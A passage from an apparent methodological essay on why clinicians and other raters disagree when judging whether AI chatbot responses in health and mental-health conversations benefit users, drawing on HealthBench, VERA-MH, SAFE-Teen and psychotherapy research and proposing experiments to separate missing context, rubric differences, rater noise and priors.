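| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or phrasing is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or phrasing was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), though that interval is compatible with a disagreement rate from about 11% to 16%.

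Medical uncertainty need not divide physicians who are judging a response rather than deciding which treatment works, because they can agree that the evidence is mixed and that a good response should make this clear. Missing facts about the user can divide them. If a user asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller and doesn't mention being pregnant, one physician may picture a healthy adult while another worries about patients who shouldn't take it. They then judge the same response against different imagined users, much as psychiatrist B described.

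A second set of labels supports this. Among 3,230 cases labelled for context, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of those with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough. This suggests that giving a panel judging benefit a few more facts about the user may reduce disagreement more than avoiding topics on which the research is unsettled.

### Did the groups have different criteria?

The comparison may be confounded, because physicians may have judged the groups against different criteria. A natural criterion for an incomplete message is whether the response asks for the missing detail. For a complete message, it might be whether the response answers directly without needless warnings. If physicians find the first criterion harder to apply, they will disagree more on incomplete messages even if the missing information causes none of the disagreement.

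Borgohain and Mariathas don't report a comparison that holds the criterion fixed. Their three groups together have a disagreement rate of 19.2%, the same as the hedging cluster, so the uncertainty labels may apply only to conversations in that cluster. That would make the groups more alike than three random sets of cases, but the criteria could still differ between groups.

Criteria account for only 3.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, but disagreement rates could still differ enough between criteria to matter. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 22.5% is 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174, and the square root of 3.9% of that is 0.08. A typical criterion's disagreement rate is therefore about 8 percentage points above or below the average. If the incomplete messages had mostly harder criteria and the complete ones mostly easier criteria, that difference alone could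 produce a gap close to the observed 15 points.

The groups may also differ in how often the criteria are met. At HealthBench's overall kappa of 0.36, physicians would disagree in about 13% of cases if 88% of the labels were "met", and in 28% if only 67% were. Missing information might then cause more responses to fail, or come close to failing, without making any individual judgment less well posed. Borgohain and Mariathas could check both possibilities with their existing data by reporting kappa for each group and comparing groups within the same criterion. If no criterion appears in more than one group, they would need new ratings to tell the explanations apart.

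### How much 3.4% explains

The uncertainty labels explain 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even with better-designed conversations. The 3.4% is a pseudo R², a rough counterpart of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes. It could never come near 100% with two physicians per case, because even when the profession is evenly divided, two physicians disagree only half the time. If all the disagreement in this subset came from evenly divided cases, labels that identified those cases perfectly would yield a pseudo R² of only about 46%. The 3.4% is still small compared with that maximum, but less so than compared with 100%.

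The effect looks larger when measured by disagreement rates. If supplying the missing facts reduced disagreement in the third group from 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate in the subset would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, a drop of nearly a third. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that missing information is the cause and that all of it can be supplied. It is consistent with the 3.4% figure, because a feature can account for many disagreements and still predict poorly which cases will be disputed.

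Borgohain and Mariathas note that the labels are also crude. They apply to the user's whole message, but a missing fact may matter for only one criterion. A user's age might determine whether a recommended dose is safe, but not whether the response is easy to understand. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest asking physicians to mark which combinations of response and criterion lack information. In a panel rating support conversations, each expert could add a line naming the fact that would most change the rating. If several experts independently name the same fact, the evaluator probably knows which fact to supply.

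Even when the message was complete and the medical question was settled, physicians still disagreed in 13.2% of cases. Some of that disagreement must come from borderline responses and differing thresholds, and some from occasion noise, which HealthBench can't measure because no physician judged the same case twice.

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) offers some evidence that avoids the problem of different criteria, because two clinical experts applied the same items to short patient descriptions. Some descriptions were based on a cognitive formulation, an account of the thoughts and habits that keep a patient's problem going. For these, the experts' agreement on whether the parts of such an account were present was between 0.82 and 0.95. For descriptions produced without a formulation, agreement fell to 0.43 on the patient's sense of threat and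 0.54 on coping strategies. Agreement on the formal diagnostic symptoms stayed almost perfect throughout, so carelessness doesn't explain the fall. The experts were judging what a description contained, which is easier than judging whether a reply would help, and the descriptions may have differed in other ways too. But agreement fell only on the items whose content was no longer reliably in the text.

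## Changing one condition to find the cause

HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when the user had left something out, but they may also have judged those responses against harder criteria. Comparing existing groups can rarely separate these explanations, so the evaluator needs an experiment that keeps the transcripts the same and changes one thing about how experts rate them, to see whether agreement changes.

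The evaluator can give the experts more facts about the user, sharpen the rubric, ask the same experts again later, let them discuss their ratings, or ask for ratings without the transcript. People remember conversations they have rated, so when the change concerns facts or the rubric, it's best to split the panel at random. One half rates a transcript with the change and the other half rates it without, then the halves swap roles on the next transcript. Every expert works under both conditions, so a strict expert affects both about equally.

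Small experiments will detect only large effects. Suppose one pair of experts rates each transcript, and pairs agree 70% of the time. The evaluator needs about 290 transcripts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% agreement at the usual 5% significance level. Having more experts rate each transcript reduces that number.

### Adding facts about the user

The evaluator changes only what the experts know about the user's life and keeps the conversation, the question and the scale the same. In the cancelled-dinner case, one group of clinicians might learn that the woman works nights and cancelled after a double shift, while another might learn that she has turned down every invitation since March. A comparison group would get only the transcript.

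If the clinicians in each informed group agree more than those in the comparison group, and the two informed groups give different average ratings, the missing fact was causing disagreement. If the averages differ but agreement doesn't rise, the fact affects the ratings but clinicians draw different conclusions from it, which suggests a missing standard. If neither the averages nor the level of agreement differs, the evaluator may have supplied the wrong fact, or the disagreement may have another cause.

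In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much a user's circumstances can change the rating of the same AI response. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users, the most vulnerable of whom had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

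The same responses scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Two clinicians who applied the same standard but pictured different users could therefore differ by two or three points.

That is only a possibility, because the rater was a model and Kempermann and colleagues didn't check its scores against experts. They also measured how the scores changed, not whether several raters agreed more. Their profiles do help in deciding which facts to supply. Professionals ranked 14 facts about a user by their relevance to safe advice, and ordinary chatbot users ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention them. On health questions, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average.

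Despite that overlap, even a fairly forthcoming user may leave out something that changes the rating. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts to the user's question so that the chatbots could adapt their answers. The score for highly vulnerable users rose only to almost 4, about a point below the score the rater gave without the profile.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, asked crowdworkers to choose the better of two AI responses to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some crowdworkers also saw invented follow-up questions and answers about the user, for example that the user had high blood pressure. The responses were the same in both conditions. With the extra facts, the share of judgments that matched the majority choice among three raters rose from 71% to 75%, 66% to 71% and 71% to 74% for the three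 pairs of AI models compared. None of these increases was statistically significant.

Those percentages suggest more agreement than there is. Three people who choose at random between two responses will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, for an average score of 75%. If they also choose "tie" a third of the time, the average falls to 63%. All six of the crowdworkers' figures are between 63% and 75%, so they show little agreement with or without the facts.

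The design also changed two things at once. Raters who saw the follow-up answers had more information, but they also had to check each response against every answer before choosing. Even a clear rise in agreement could have come from either the information or the checking.

More context can lower agreement. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers judge film recommendations from 40 dialogues and varied how much of the earlier dialogue they saw. For the usefulness question, the crowdworkers also saw the user's next message.

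| What raters saw of the earlier dialogue | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Raters can better judge whether a film fits a request when they know more about the request. Usefulness is closer to benefit, and the full dialogue sometimes gave raters conflicting evidence about it. For example, a recommender might repeat a film that had already come up, and the user might then say they would watch it. Presumably, some raters counted the repetition against the reply, while others accepted what the user said.

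These differences are small and come from non-experts on only 40 items. Still, the last row suggests that an evaluator should supply the one or two facts that experts say they need rather than the user's whole history.

### Sharpening the rubric

A sharper rubric changes the standard for judging benefit but keeps the transcripts, the experts and their information the same. If agreement rises, the experts had been using different standards. If it doesn't, the rubric may not have addressed the point in dispute, or the experts may disagree for another reason.

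The largest rise comes from VERA-MH, which the mental health company Spring Health developed to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early round of clinician ratings, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one. In both rounds, at least three clinicians rated each simulated conversation on five dimensions.

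| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training, calibration, and feedback between sets |
| Rating form | Five options per dimension, not clearly distinguished | Four options per dimension, tied to 30 specific items |
| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | about 0.15 at most | 0.77 |

The kappa of 0.15 is an estimate. Clinicians in the early round rated 46% of the chatbots' behavior as best practice and 7% as actively damaging. The remaining 47% fell into the other two categories (Belli and colleagues merged two of the five options). Any split between those two would produce at least 33% agreement by chance, so the observed agreement of 43% gives a kappa of 0.15 or less.

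An improvement this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the training, the panel and the conversations changed too. An evaluator could isolate the rubric's effect by having two equally trained groups rate the same conversations using different forms.

In the later round, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations, each up to 20 turns long, between AI-generated users and three chatbots. One psychologist and two counselors or therapists rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The clinicians assessed whether the chatbot detected signs of risk, confirmed the risk, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or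 "not relevant".

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 across all five dimensions (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). The three clinicians all agreed on 336 of 450 judgments, split two to one on 113, and gave three different ratings on one. Alpha varied between dimensions. The mix of ratings also differed greatly between dimensions, so pooling them probably raises the overall alpha, as it did in DistressBench.

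Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after each set of 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first set, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. These figures are cumulative, so agreement on the second and third sets was probably about 0.75 each. Agreement did not visibly rise after the feedback, although the feedback may have kept the clinicians' ratings from diverging further. Each set also came from a different chatbot, and some chatbots were harder to rate consistently than others.

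### Did the rubric answer the question or replace it?

The clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. It made up 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of ratings, compared with 51 between "best practice" and "suboptimal". If experts shared a standard and differed only in strictness, most of their disagreements should be between neighboring ratings.

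The scoring rule explains some of this. The most serious fault on a dimension determines its rating, so one clinician who ticks one harmful item moves the rating from the top of the scale to the bottom. Bentley and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The middle option also isn't always a milder version of the worst one. For confirming risk, a chatbot is rated "suboptimal" if it asks *too many* safety questions and "high potential for harm" if it fails to ask a clear one. Suppose it asks, "Are you feeling safe tonight?" A clinician who thinks that question is direct enough chooses "best practice", while a colleague who thinks it too vague has to choose "high potential for harm", at the other end of the scale, even though the two read the question in nearly the same way.

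Bentley and colleagues have published the ratings, so other researchers can check whether a few items account for most of the extreme splits. If so, worked examples might remove those splits. Bentley and colleagues think the definitions for guiding users to human care need the most work, since clinicians disagreed on 34% of those judgments, compared with 25% overall.

Missing information may also contribute to the disagreement in that dimension. Several of its items apply only if the user is in immediate danger, which the clinicians had to judge for themselves. Their estimates of the user's risk matched the level in the simulated user's instructions 72% of the time, and 53 of the 59 estimates that didn't match were too low. Telling half the clinicians the intended level would show whether better definitions or better information would reduce disagreement more.

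An agreement of 0.77 is good for a hard subject, but its meaning depends on what the clinicians agreed about. Over half of the ratings for confirming risk were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot never checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. An expert can settle that by looking for the question in the transcript, but finding it doesn't establish that asking it helped the user. A chatbot could ask the question, supply a crisis line and encourage the user to call a friend, and still leave the user feeling that they had received an impersonal, standard response.

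The rubric therefore replaced the question of benefit with a narrower one about good practice. That is sensible for a safety test, and Bentley and colleagues don't claim to have measured benefit. They say they don't yet know whether the results carry over to outcomes for real users. But the agreement figure applies only to judgments of good practice, so it can't be used as a measure of agreement about benefit.

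To test whether a rubric has also made the broad question answerable, an evaluator can give the rubric to half the experts and then ask all of them, "Did this conversation help the user?" If the experts with the rubric agree more on that question than those without it, the rubric has given them a shared standard for benefit. If they agree on every rubric item but still split on the broad question, the rubric has only hidden their disagreement about benefit.

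All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared employer may have raised their agreement. Outsiders might rate the conversations differently, just as the American and British psychiatrists differed when they watched the same tapes. A second panel from another organization, with the same rubric and training, would show how much of the 0.77 the rubric can produce without a shared employer.

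### Asking the same expert again

For a repeat rating, the same expert rates the same conversation again after some time, with all other conditions unchanged and without seeing the earlier rating. The evaluator then compares how often experts match their own earlier ratings with how often they match each other's.

The clearest evidence comes from pathology. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 pathologists diagnose the same breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. For atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time and agreed with one another 43% of the time. For invasive cancer, the figures were 92% and 89%.

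When pathologists repeated their diagnoses, they agreed with their own earlier ones only ten percentage points more often than with their colleagues'. Rival schools of thought about atypia are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the 43%. Two experts who contradict themselves that often will frequently disagree even if their standards are identical.

With numerical ratings, the evaluator can estimate how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. If an expert's standards haven't shifted in the meantime, the two ratings of a conversation differ only because of noise, and both ratings contain it. So

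occasion noise = ½ × average squared difference between an expert's two ratings

Suppose the remaining variance is 0.6 after removing differences between conversations and between experts' averages. If the average squared difference between an expert's first and second ratings of the same transcript is 0.8, occasion noise is half that, 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for case-specific disagreement. So two thirds of the variance that looked like disagreement between experts came from each expert's own inconsistency.

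An expert who gives the same item two different ratings may have made a slip, or the item may be indeterminate. To tell which, the evaluator can ask each time for a response set (every rating the expert would accept). A second rating inside the first set suggests that the item is indeterminate, while one outside it suggests that the expert overlooked something or has changed their mind.

The interval between ratings matters because experts may remember their answers after a few days, while after a year they may have learned more about chatbots and changed their standards. If an expert's second ratings are consistently lower, a change of standard seems more likely than noise.

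We still lack this kind of evidence for clinicians' ratings of AI conversations. Bentley and colleagues reran their model judges on the same conversations but report no repeat ratings from the clinicians, so we don't know how many of the 229 disagreements would have come out differently if the same people had rated the conversations again a month later. Benefit ratings may well be less stable than diagnoses of invasive cancer, but nobody has measured this yet.

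Repeat ratings are also a control for the other experiments. Suppose experts change 20% of their ratings when only the date has changed. If they change 25% after reading extra facts about the user, the facts account for very little of the change.

### Letting the experts discuss their ratings

In a discussion test, experts rate a transcript alone, explain their reasons to each other, and rate it alone again. The transcript and the question stay the same, but by the second rating each expert has heard what the others noticed and how they weighed it.

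Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tried this with online workers on two text-classification tasks, one more objective and one more subjective. Whether a group resolved a dispute depended on how strongly the workers disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. Schaekermann and colleagues later studied experts who classify sleep stages, in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019). The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines helped predict which disagreements arose and which remained after discussion.

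An evaluator can therefore learn more from how a dispute ends than from whether it ends. If one clinician says, "I missed the line about messaging her sister," and changes the rating, the cause was a slip. If two clinicians discover that one was rating the effect on tonight's relief and the other the effect on next month's dinner, the question lacked a shared standard. If neither changes their rating but each calls the other's reasonable, the item is probably indeterminate. If neither changes their rating and each thinks the other is wrong, they hold different standards, and more discussion is unlikely to help. The evaluator should ask every expert to write down why they changed or kept a rating.

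The main objection to this test, which Jafari and colleagues raised against further calibration, is that experts may simply conform to a senior colleague or to the majority. Agreement rises whether experts conform or find an answer, so the rise alone can't show which happened.

Comparing several panels shows the difference. Suppose 70% of clinicians think a conversation helped and 30% think it didn't. Two picked at random agree 58% of the time. Suppose they then discuss the case in panels of three, and everyone adopts their panel's majority view. Agreement within each panel is now 100%, but 78% of panels settle on "helped" and 22% on "didn't help", so two panels agree only 66% of the time. Most of the apparent gain came from people joining their own panel's majority. If discussion had drawn attention to something decisive in the transcript, the separate panels should have reached the same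 answer.

Asking the experts to rate the conversation again in private also helps, particularly some weeks later. A clinician who gave in to a colleague may well go back to their original rating.

In work on AI conversations, experts mostly discuss the rubric before the final ratings. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test for chatbots that talk to adolescents. Clinicians helped refine its 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring. Ten clinicians then rated 30 simulated conversations, with three working independently on each. They first decided whether a criterion applied and then whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it.

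At least two of the three clinicians agreed on 612 of 658 combinations of conversation and criterion. The other 46, or 7%, had no majority, compared with one judgment in 450 in the later VERA-MH round. Many rounds of discussion therefore did not guarantee agreement. With a long list of criteria, clinicians can also disagree about whether each criterion applies. But Mock and colleagues have no ratings from before the discussions, so they can't show how much the discussions helped. Agreement might have been far lower without them.

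### Rating without the transcript

The most direct way to measure priors is to ask the experts for a rating before they read the transcript. An evaluator might write, "A woman who has cancelled dinner with her sister asks an AI chatbot whether that makes her a bad sister. How likely is it that the conversation helped her?" The experts give a probability, then read the transcript and give another. Only the evidence changes between the two ratings. This test is a proposal, and it would be easy to try.

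By Bayes' rule, dividing each expert's later odds by their earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio that the expert implicitly assigned to the transcript. The figures below are invented.

| Expert | Before reading | After reading | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90% | 3 |
| B | 25% | 50% | 3 |
| C | 50% | 25% | ⅓ |

After reading, A and B are still 40 percentage points apart, but they learned the same thing from the conversation, so their disagreement comes from their priors. B and C are closer together, at 50% and 25%, yet they drew opposite conclusions from the same words, so the evaluator should ask C why the conversation looks like a bad sign.

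An expert may take the transcript into account and still barely change their rating after reading it. For example, an expert who expects a chatbot to be kind and a little bland has no reason to change their rating if the conversation turns out that way. The evaluator should pair each description with two transcripts, one where the chatbot handles the problem well and one where it handles it badly. Experts who rate both about the same are relying on what they expected beforehand.

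Writing down a first guess may also bias experts' later ratings toward it. To check, the evaluator can have some experts rate the transcript without guessing first and see whether their ratings vary more. Changing "an AI chatbot" to "a counselor" in the description would show how much the first guess depends on the conversation being with an AI.

The closest existing evidence comes from the film study by Siro and colleagues, although all of their raters saw the recommendation itself. Raters who saw none of the earlier dialogue judged more responses relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues think people tend to approve when they lack the information to find fault.

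Kappa for usefulness was 0.64 when raters saw none of the earlier dialogue and 0.56 when they saw all of it, so raters agreed moderately well within each condition. But the usefulness labels from the two conditions matched only about 15% of the time. The raters who saw no earlier dialogue had largely agreed on labels that the better-informed raters rejected, yet an evaluator who looked only at kappa would have preferred their labels.

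### Reading the results together

It makes sense to start with repeat ratings, because they show how much ratings vary when nothing has been changed. Facts and rubrics are best tested in one experiment with four groups, which receive the facts, the rubric, both or neither. Knowing that the woman has cancelled three times this month may not help two clinicians agree until they have settled whether a helpful reply should discourage her from withdrawing. Facts alone and a rubric alone could then each appear to make no difference, even though the two together would improve agreement.

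The table pairs patterns of results with their likeliest causes. More than one row can apply to the same set of conversations.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Extra facts raise agreement, and different facts lead to different ratings of the same reply | The transcript lacks information the experts need |
| Extra facts move the ratings but not the agreement, and a sharper rubric raises agreement | The experts had no shared standard |
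| A rubric raises agreement on its own items, but not on whether the conversation helped | The rubric has replaced the question with a narrower one |
| Experts match their own earlier ratings hardly more often than they match each other's | Occasion noise or indeterminate items, which response sets can tell apart |
| After discussion, separate panels reach the same answer, and experts say what they had overlooked | Slips in the first reading |
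| After discussion, each panel agrees internally but the panels differ from each other | Conformity within panels |
| Experts repeat their own ratings, keep them after discussion, and accept each other's as reasonable | More than one answer is reasonable |
| Experts repeat their own ratings, keep them after discussion, and reject each other's | Different standards or values |
| Ratings from a one-line description barely change after reading, whether the transcript is good or bad | Priors |

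## Checking agreed judgments against users' reports and outcomes

A panel can pass every test so far and still be wrong about benefit. Suppose ten clinicians all rate the cancelled-dinner conversation 2 out of 5, give the same rating a month later, and agree on the reason, which is that reassurance makes it easier for the woman to keep withdrawing. Their judgment is well posed, but the theory behind it may be mistaken. People who feel less guilty may be quicker to get back in touch with a sister, in which case the clinicians marked the reply down for reassurance that helped.

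The clinicians could also judge the words correctly and still misjudge the benefit, because the benefit depends on what the woman does next. The suggestion to message her sister may be the most useful line in the conversation if she does it in the morning, but it does nothing if she forgets. The transcript ends the night before, so nobody can tell from it which happened.

Psychologists distinguish reliability from validity. Ratings are reliable if they come out much the same whoever gives them and whenever they give them. They are valid if they measure what the evaluator wants to measure, which here is benefit. Low reliability limits validity, as a standard formula shows:

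highest possible correlation with an outcome = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.30 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.84, the maximum correlation between them is 0.50. Raising the experts' reliability to 0.80 raises that maximum to 0.82, but doesn't guarantee a higher correlation. Ten clinicians with the same mistaken theory could produce ratings with a reliability near 1 and a zero or negative correlation with the outcome.

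### Three meanings of "helped"

Before checking ratings against anything, the evaluator has to decide what they ought to match.

| Target | In the cancelled-dinner case | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | The chatbot suggests a practical step and doesn't lecture | The text and an agreed standard |
| Benefit the user feels | The woman feels less guilty that night | Her own rating, given in private |
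| Later change in the user's life | She sees her sister more often over the next month | Follow-up, and a comparison with similar people who got a different reply |

A conversation can succeed on one of these and fail on another. The woman might feel much better and cancel again next week. Or the chatbot might ask how often she cancels, and the question might annoy her that evening but stay on her mind until she calls her sister. Her own rating is the best evidence of how she felt, but it isn't enough to tell whether her life improved.

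### When the people who got the support rated it too

For one of their four collections, Kumar and colleagues could compare the experts' judgments with those of the people who had received the support. These people had described their situation in a voice recording, then read a stranger's reply and rated how it made them feel. So when the experts judged whether a reply would make someone feel understood, they were predicting feelings that a real person had reported.

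The experts agreed fairly well with one another. On each of the nine questions for this collection, the median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was at least 0.55. Their agreement with the recipients was much lower, with a median of 0.11 on six of the nine questions. On those six, crowdworkers came closer to the recipients, with a median of 0.33. (The paper's wording leaves open whether the recipients answered all nine questions or only those six.)

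The gap between 0.11 and 0.33 is uncertain because the sample had only 50 conversations. If these kappas behave roughly like correlations, the 95% confidence interval on a single question runs from about −0.17 to 0.38 for the experts and from 0.06 to 0.56 for the crowdworkers. Taking the median of six questions doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, since the experts answered most of the nine questions almost as if they were one.

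Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the crowdworkers understood the recipients better. They suggest that both groups inflated their ratings to give answers others would approve of (social desirability), and that this made the ratings look alike.

The formula for kappa with squared weights helps in judging that explanation:

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between their means)

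A and B are two sets of ratings, and the covariance measures how much they rise and fall together across conversations. If crowdworkers and recipients were both generous but had nothing else in common, the covariance would be zero, and so would kappa. Generosity alone therefore can't produce a kappa of 0.33. Crowdworkers must have rated some of the same replies higher as recipients did.

Inflation could, however, explain why the experts' kappa was so low, because a difference between means increases kappa's denominator. Suppose the experts' ratings correlated with the recipients' at 0.33, as the crowdworkers' did, but were consistently lower. If all the ratings were equally spread out, the experts' mean would have to be two standard deviations below the recipients' to reduce kappa to 0.11. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a gap of three points, which is possible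 but very large for three professionals trying to predict how people felt.

Kumar and colleagues have published their data, and the simplest check is to calculate correlations, which ignore differences between means. If the experts' ratings correlate with the recipients' about as strongly as the crowdworkers' do, the experts mostly used the scale more strictly. If the experts' correlation stays near 0.11, the experts preferred different replies from the ones that made people feel understood.

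Correlations wouldn't rule out uneven inflation, in which both lay groups were especially generous to certain replies, such as long ones. Ruling that out would take new data. An evaluator could show each person two replies to their own story and ask which one made them feel more understood, without letting the writers see the answer. A general tendency to be generous can't affect a choice between two replies. The design would therefore also fix another weakness of the comparison, which is that each recipient rated only one reply, so a high rating could reflect either a good reply or a generous recipient.

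Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may credit a supporter's good intentions, on the principle that "it's the thought that counts", while experts judge the message against a theory of good support. This is a fair criticism of crowdworkers as judges of a reply's quality. But if recipients also credit good intentions, then doing so is a sensible way to predict how a recipient will feel, and the experts' theory may make their predictions less accurate.

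### Clients, therapists and observers

Psychotherapy researchers have long compared different people's views of the same treatment, often by asking about the working alliance. This is the emotional bond between client and therapist and how far they agree on the goals and tasks of therapy. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) combined 53 studies in which clients and therapists filled in matching versions of a questionnaire.

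Clients' and therapists' ratings of the alliance correlated at 0.36, so they shared about 13% of their variance. Clients rated the alliance higher than therapists did, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the average client's rating was higher than about 74% of therapists' ratings. The difference was larger for clients with mild problems and for those with substance abuse problems.

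A more recent pilot study of online therapy, *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (2025), found a higher correlation of 0.52 between clients' and therapists' ratings, though from only a few dozen clients. That correlation would still leave nearly three quarters of the variation in clients' ratings unexplained, even though therapists, unlike experts reading a transcript, take part in the conversation.

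An expert reading a transcript is more like an outside observer of therapy. *Focus on therapeutic alliance* (Cecero, Fenton and colleagues, 2001) compared six alliance measures, some completed by observers and others by the client or the therapist, in a clinical trial of three therapies for substance dependence. All six had acceptable reliability, but observers' ratings correlated comparatively weakly with those of clients and therapists. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed with one another much better than with the recipients.

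An older study by Tichenor and Hill (1989), which researchers often cite for the same point, is much weaker evidence. Observers agreed well with one another, but their ratings had no significant relationship to the clients' or the therapists'. According to Tryon and colleagues, the study had only eight pairs of client and therapist. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so Tichenor and Hill could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

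Trained observers can pick up signs of later change even if they are poor at reproducing the client's own view of the alliance. In *Perspective is everything* (2001), Fenton, Cecero and colleagues used the same six measures on 46 sessions from a trial of treatments for substance use. Every observer-rated measure correlated significantly with treatment outcome. These correlations don't show that the alliance caused the change, since clients who are already improving may get on better with their therapists.

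Experts' ratings may still be useful when they disagree with users' reports. The ratings may predict how users will fare later better than they measure the benefit users feel. Evaluators can test this only by comparing the ratings with later outcomes.

### Therapists who didn't foresee deterioration

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) reports the best-known comparison of this kind. Michael Lambert, who worked on the study, describes its design in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015). For three weeks, twenty trainee therapists and twenty experienced ones said after every session whether they expected the client to leave therapy worse off than at the start, and whether the client was already worse off. The researchers then followed 550 clients to the end of treatment.

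They measured the outcome with the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), on which clients report their own symptoms, relationships and functioning over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007) defines a client as having deteriorated if the score rises by at least 14 points and the client leaves treatment at 64 or above, outside the normal range.

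The therapists knew the definition of deterioration and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate, but they didn't see the clients' scores. Forty clients deteriorated, and the therapists predicted only one of them.

| | Client deteriorated | Client did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist predicted deterioration | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Therapist did not | 39 | 508 | 547 |

A trainee made the one correct prediction. Lambert adds that therapists saw nearly 40% of clients as improved even though those clients were reporting more symptoms than when they started.

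The table also shows that agreement about a rare outcome is weak evidence that therapists can predict it. The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients (92.5%), but predicting that nobody would deteriorate would have been right for 510. Kappa between the predictions and the outcomes is 0.04. If a second set of therapists had judged the same clients and predicted deterioration just as rarely, the two sets would have agreed on about 99% of clients, and both would have missed nearly everyone who got worse.

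A statistical rule based on the clients' questionnaire scores did much better, although the published accounts differ. Hannan and colleagues report in their abstract that formal monitoring identified all the clients who had deteriorated by the end of treatment, and 85% of them by the third session. Lambert says it identified 36 of the 40. A later study of feedback to therapists, *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-IV feedback*, gives 36 as the number who deteriorated among a separate group of 492 clients, so the two accounts may describe different samples. Judging the rule would also require its false-alarm rate, since a rule that flagged every client would identify all 40.

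The comparison also favored the questionnaire. The rule used early OQ-45 scores to predict a later OQ-45 score, while the therapists had to predict a score on a form they never saw filled in. Scores also vary when a person hasn't changed. Given the three-week test–retest correlation of 0.84 and the spread of scores that Lambert reports, the difference between an unchanged person's two scores would have a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 14 points. Some of the 40 may only have had a bad week when they last filled in the form. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire.

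These points weaken the case for the rule more than they excuse the therapists, who identified only one of the 40 after talking to the clients in person. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, found a similar problem without asking anyone for a prediction. At a university counselling centre, they selected sessions where a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at intake and read the notes the therapist wrote afterwards.

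Therapists recorded that the client was worse in 15 of 70 such notes (21%), and didn't mention any change in 41. Hatfield and colleagues then looked at more obvious cases, where the score had worsened by 30 points or more between sessions. There were also 41 of these, and therapists recorded the deterioration in 13 (32%). Some therapists must have noticed a change without writing it down, so these figures probably understate what they knew. But a 30-point rise is more than twice the threshold for reliable change, and good practice would be to record it.

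### How far this applies to experts reading transcripts

These therapists were judging their own clients. Lambert cites surveys in which therapists estimated that about 85% of their patients did well, and in which 90% placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession. An expert reading a stranger's conversation with a chatbot has no such reason for optimism, and one who distrusts chatbots may be biased toward pessimism. The expert also knows much less about the user than the therapists knew about their clients, often having read only a single conversation.

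Clinicians can do better on other predictions. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), clinicians were right 63% of the time when they predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves after treatment. A model that predicted success for everyone was right 49% of the time. A machine-learning model was right 67% of the time, which was not significantly better than the clinicians.

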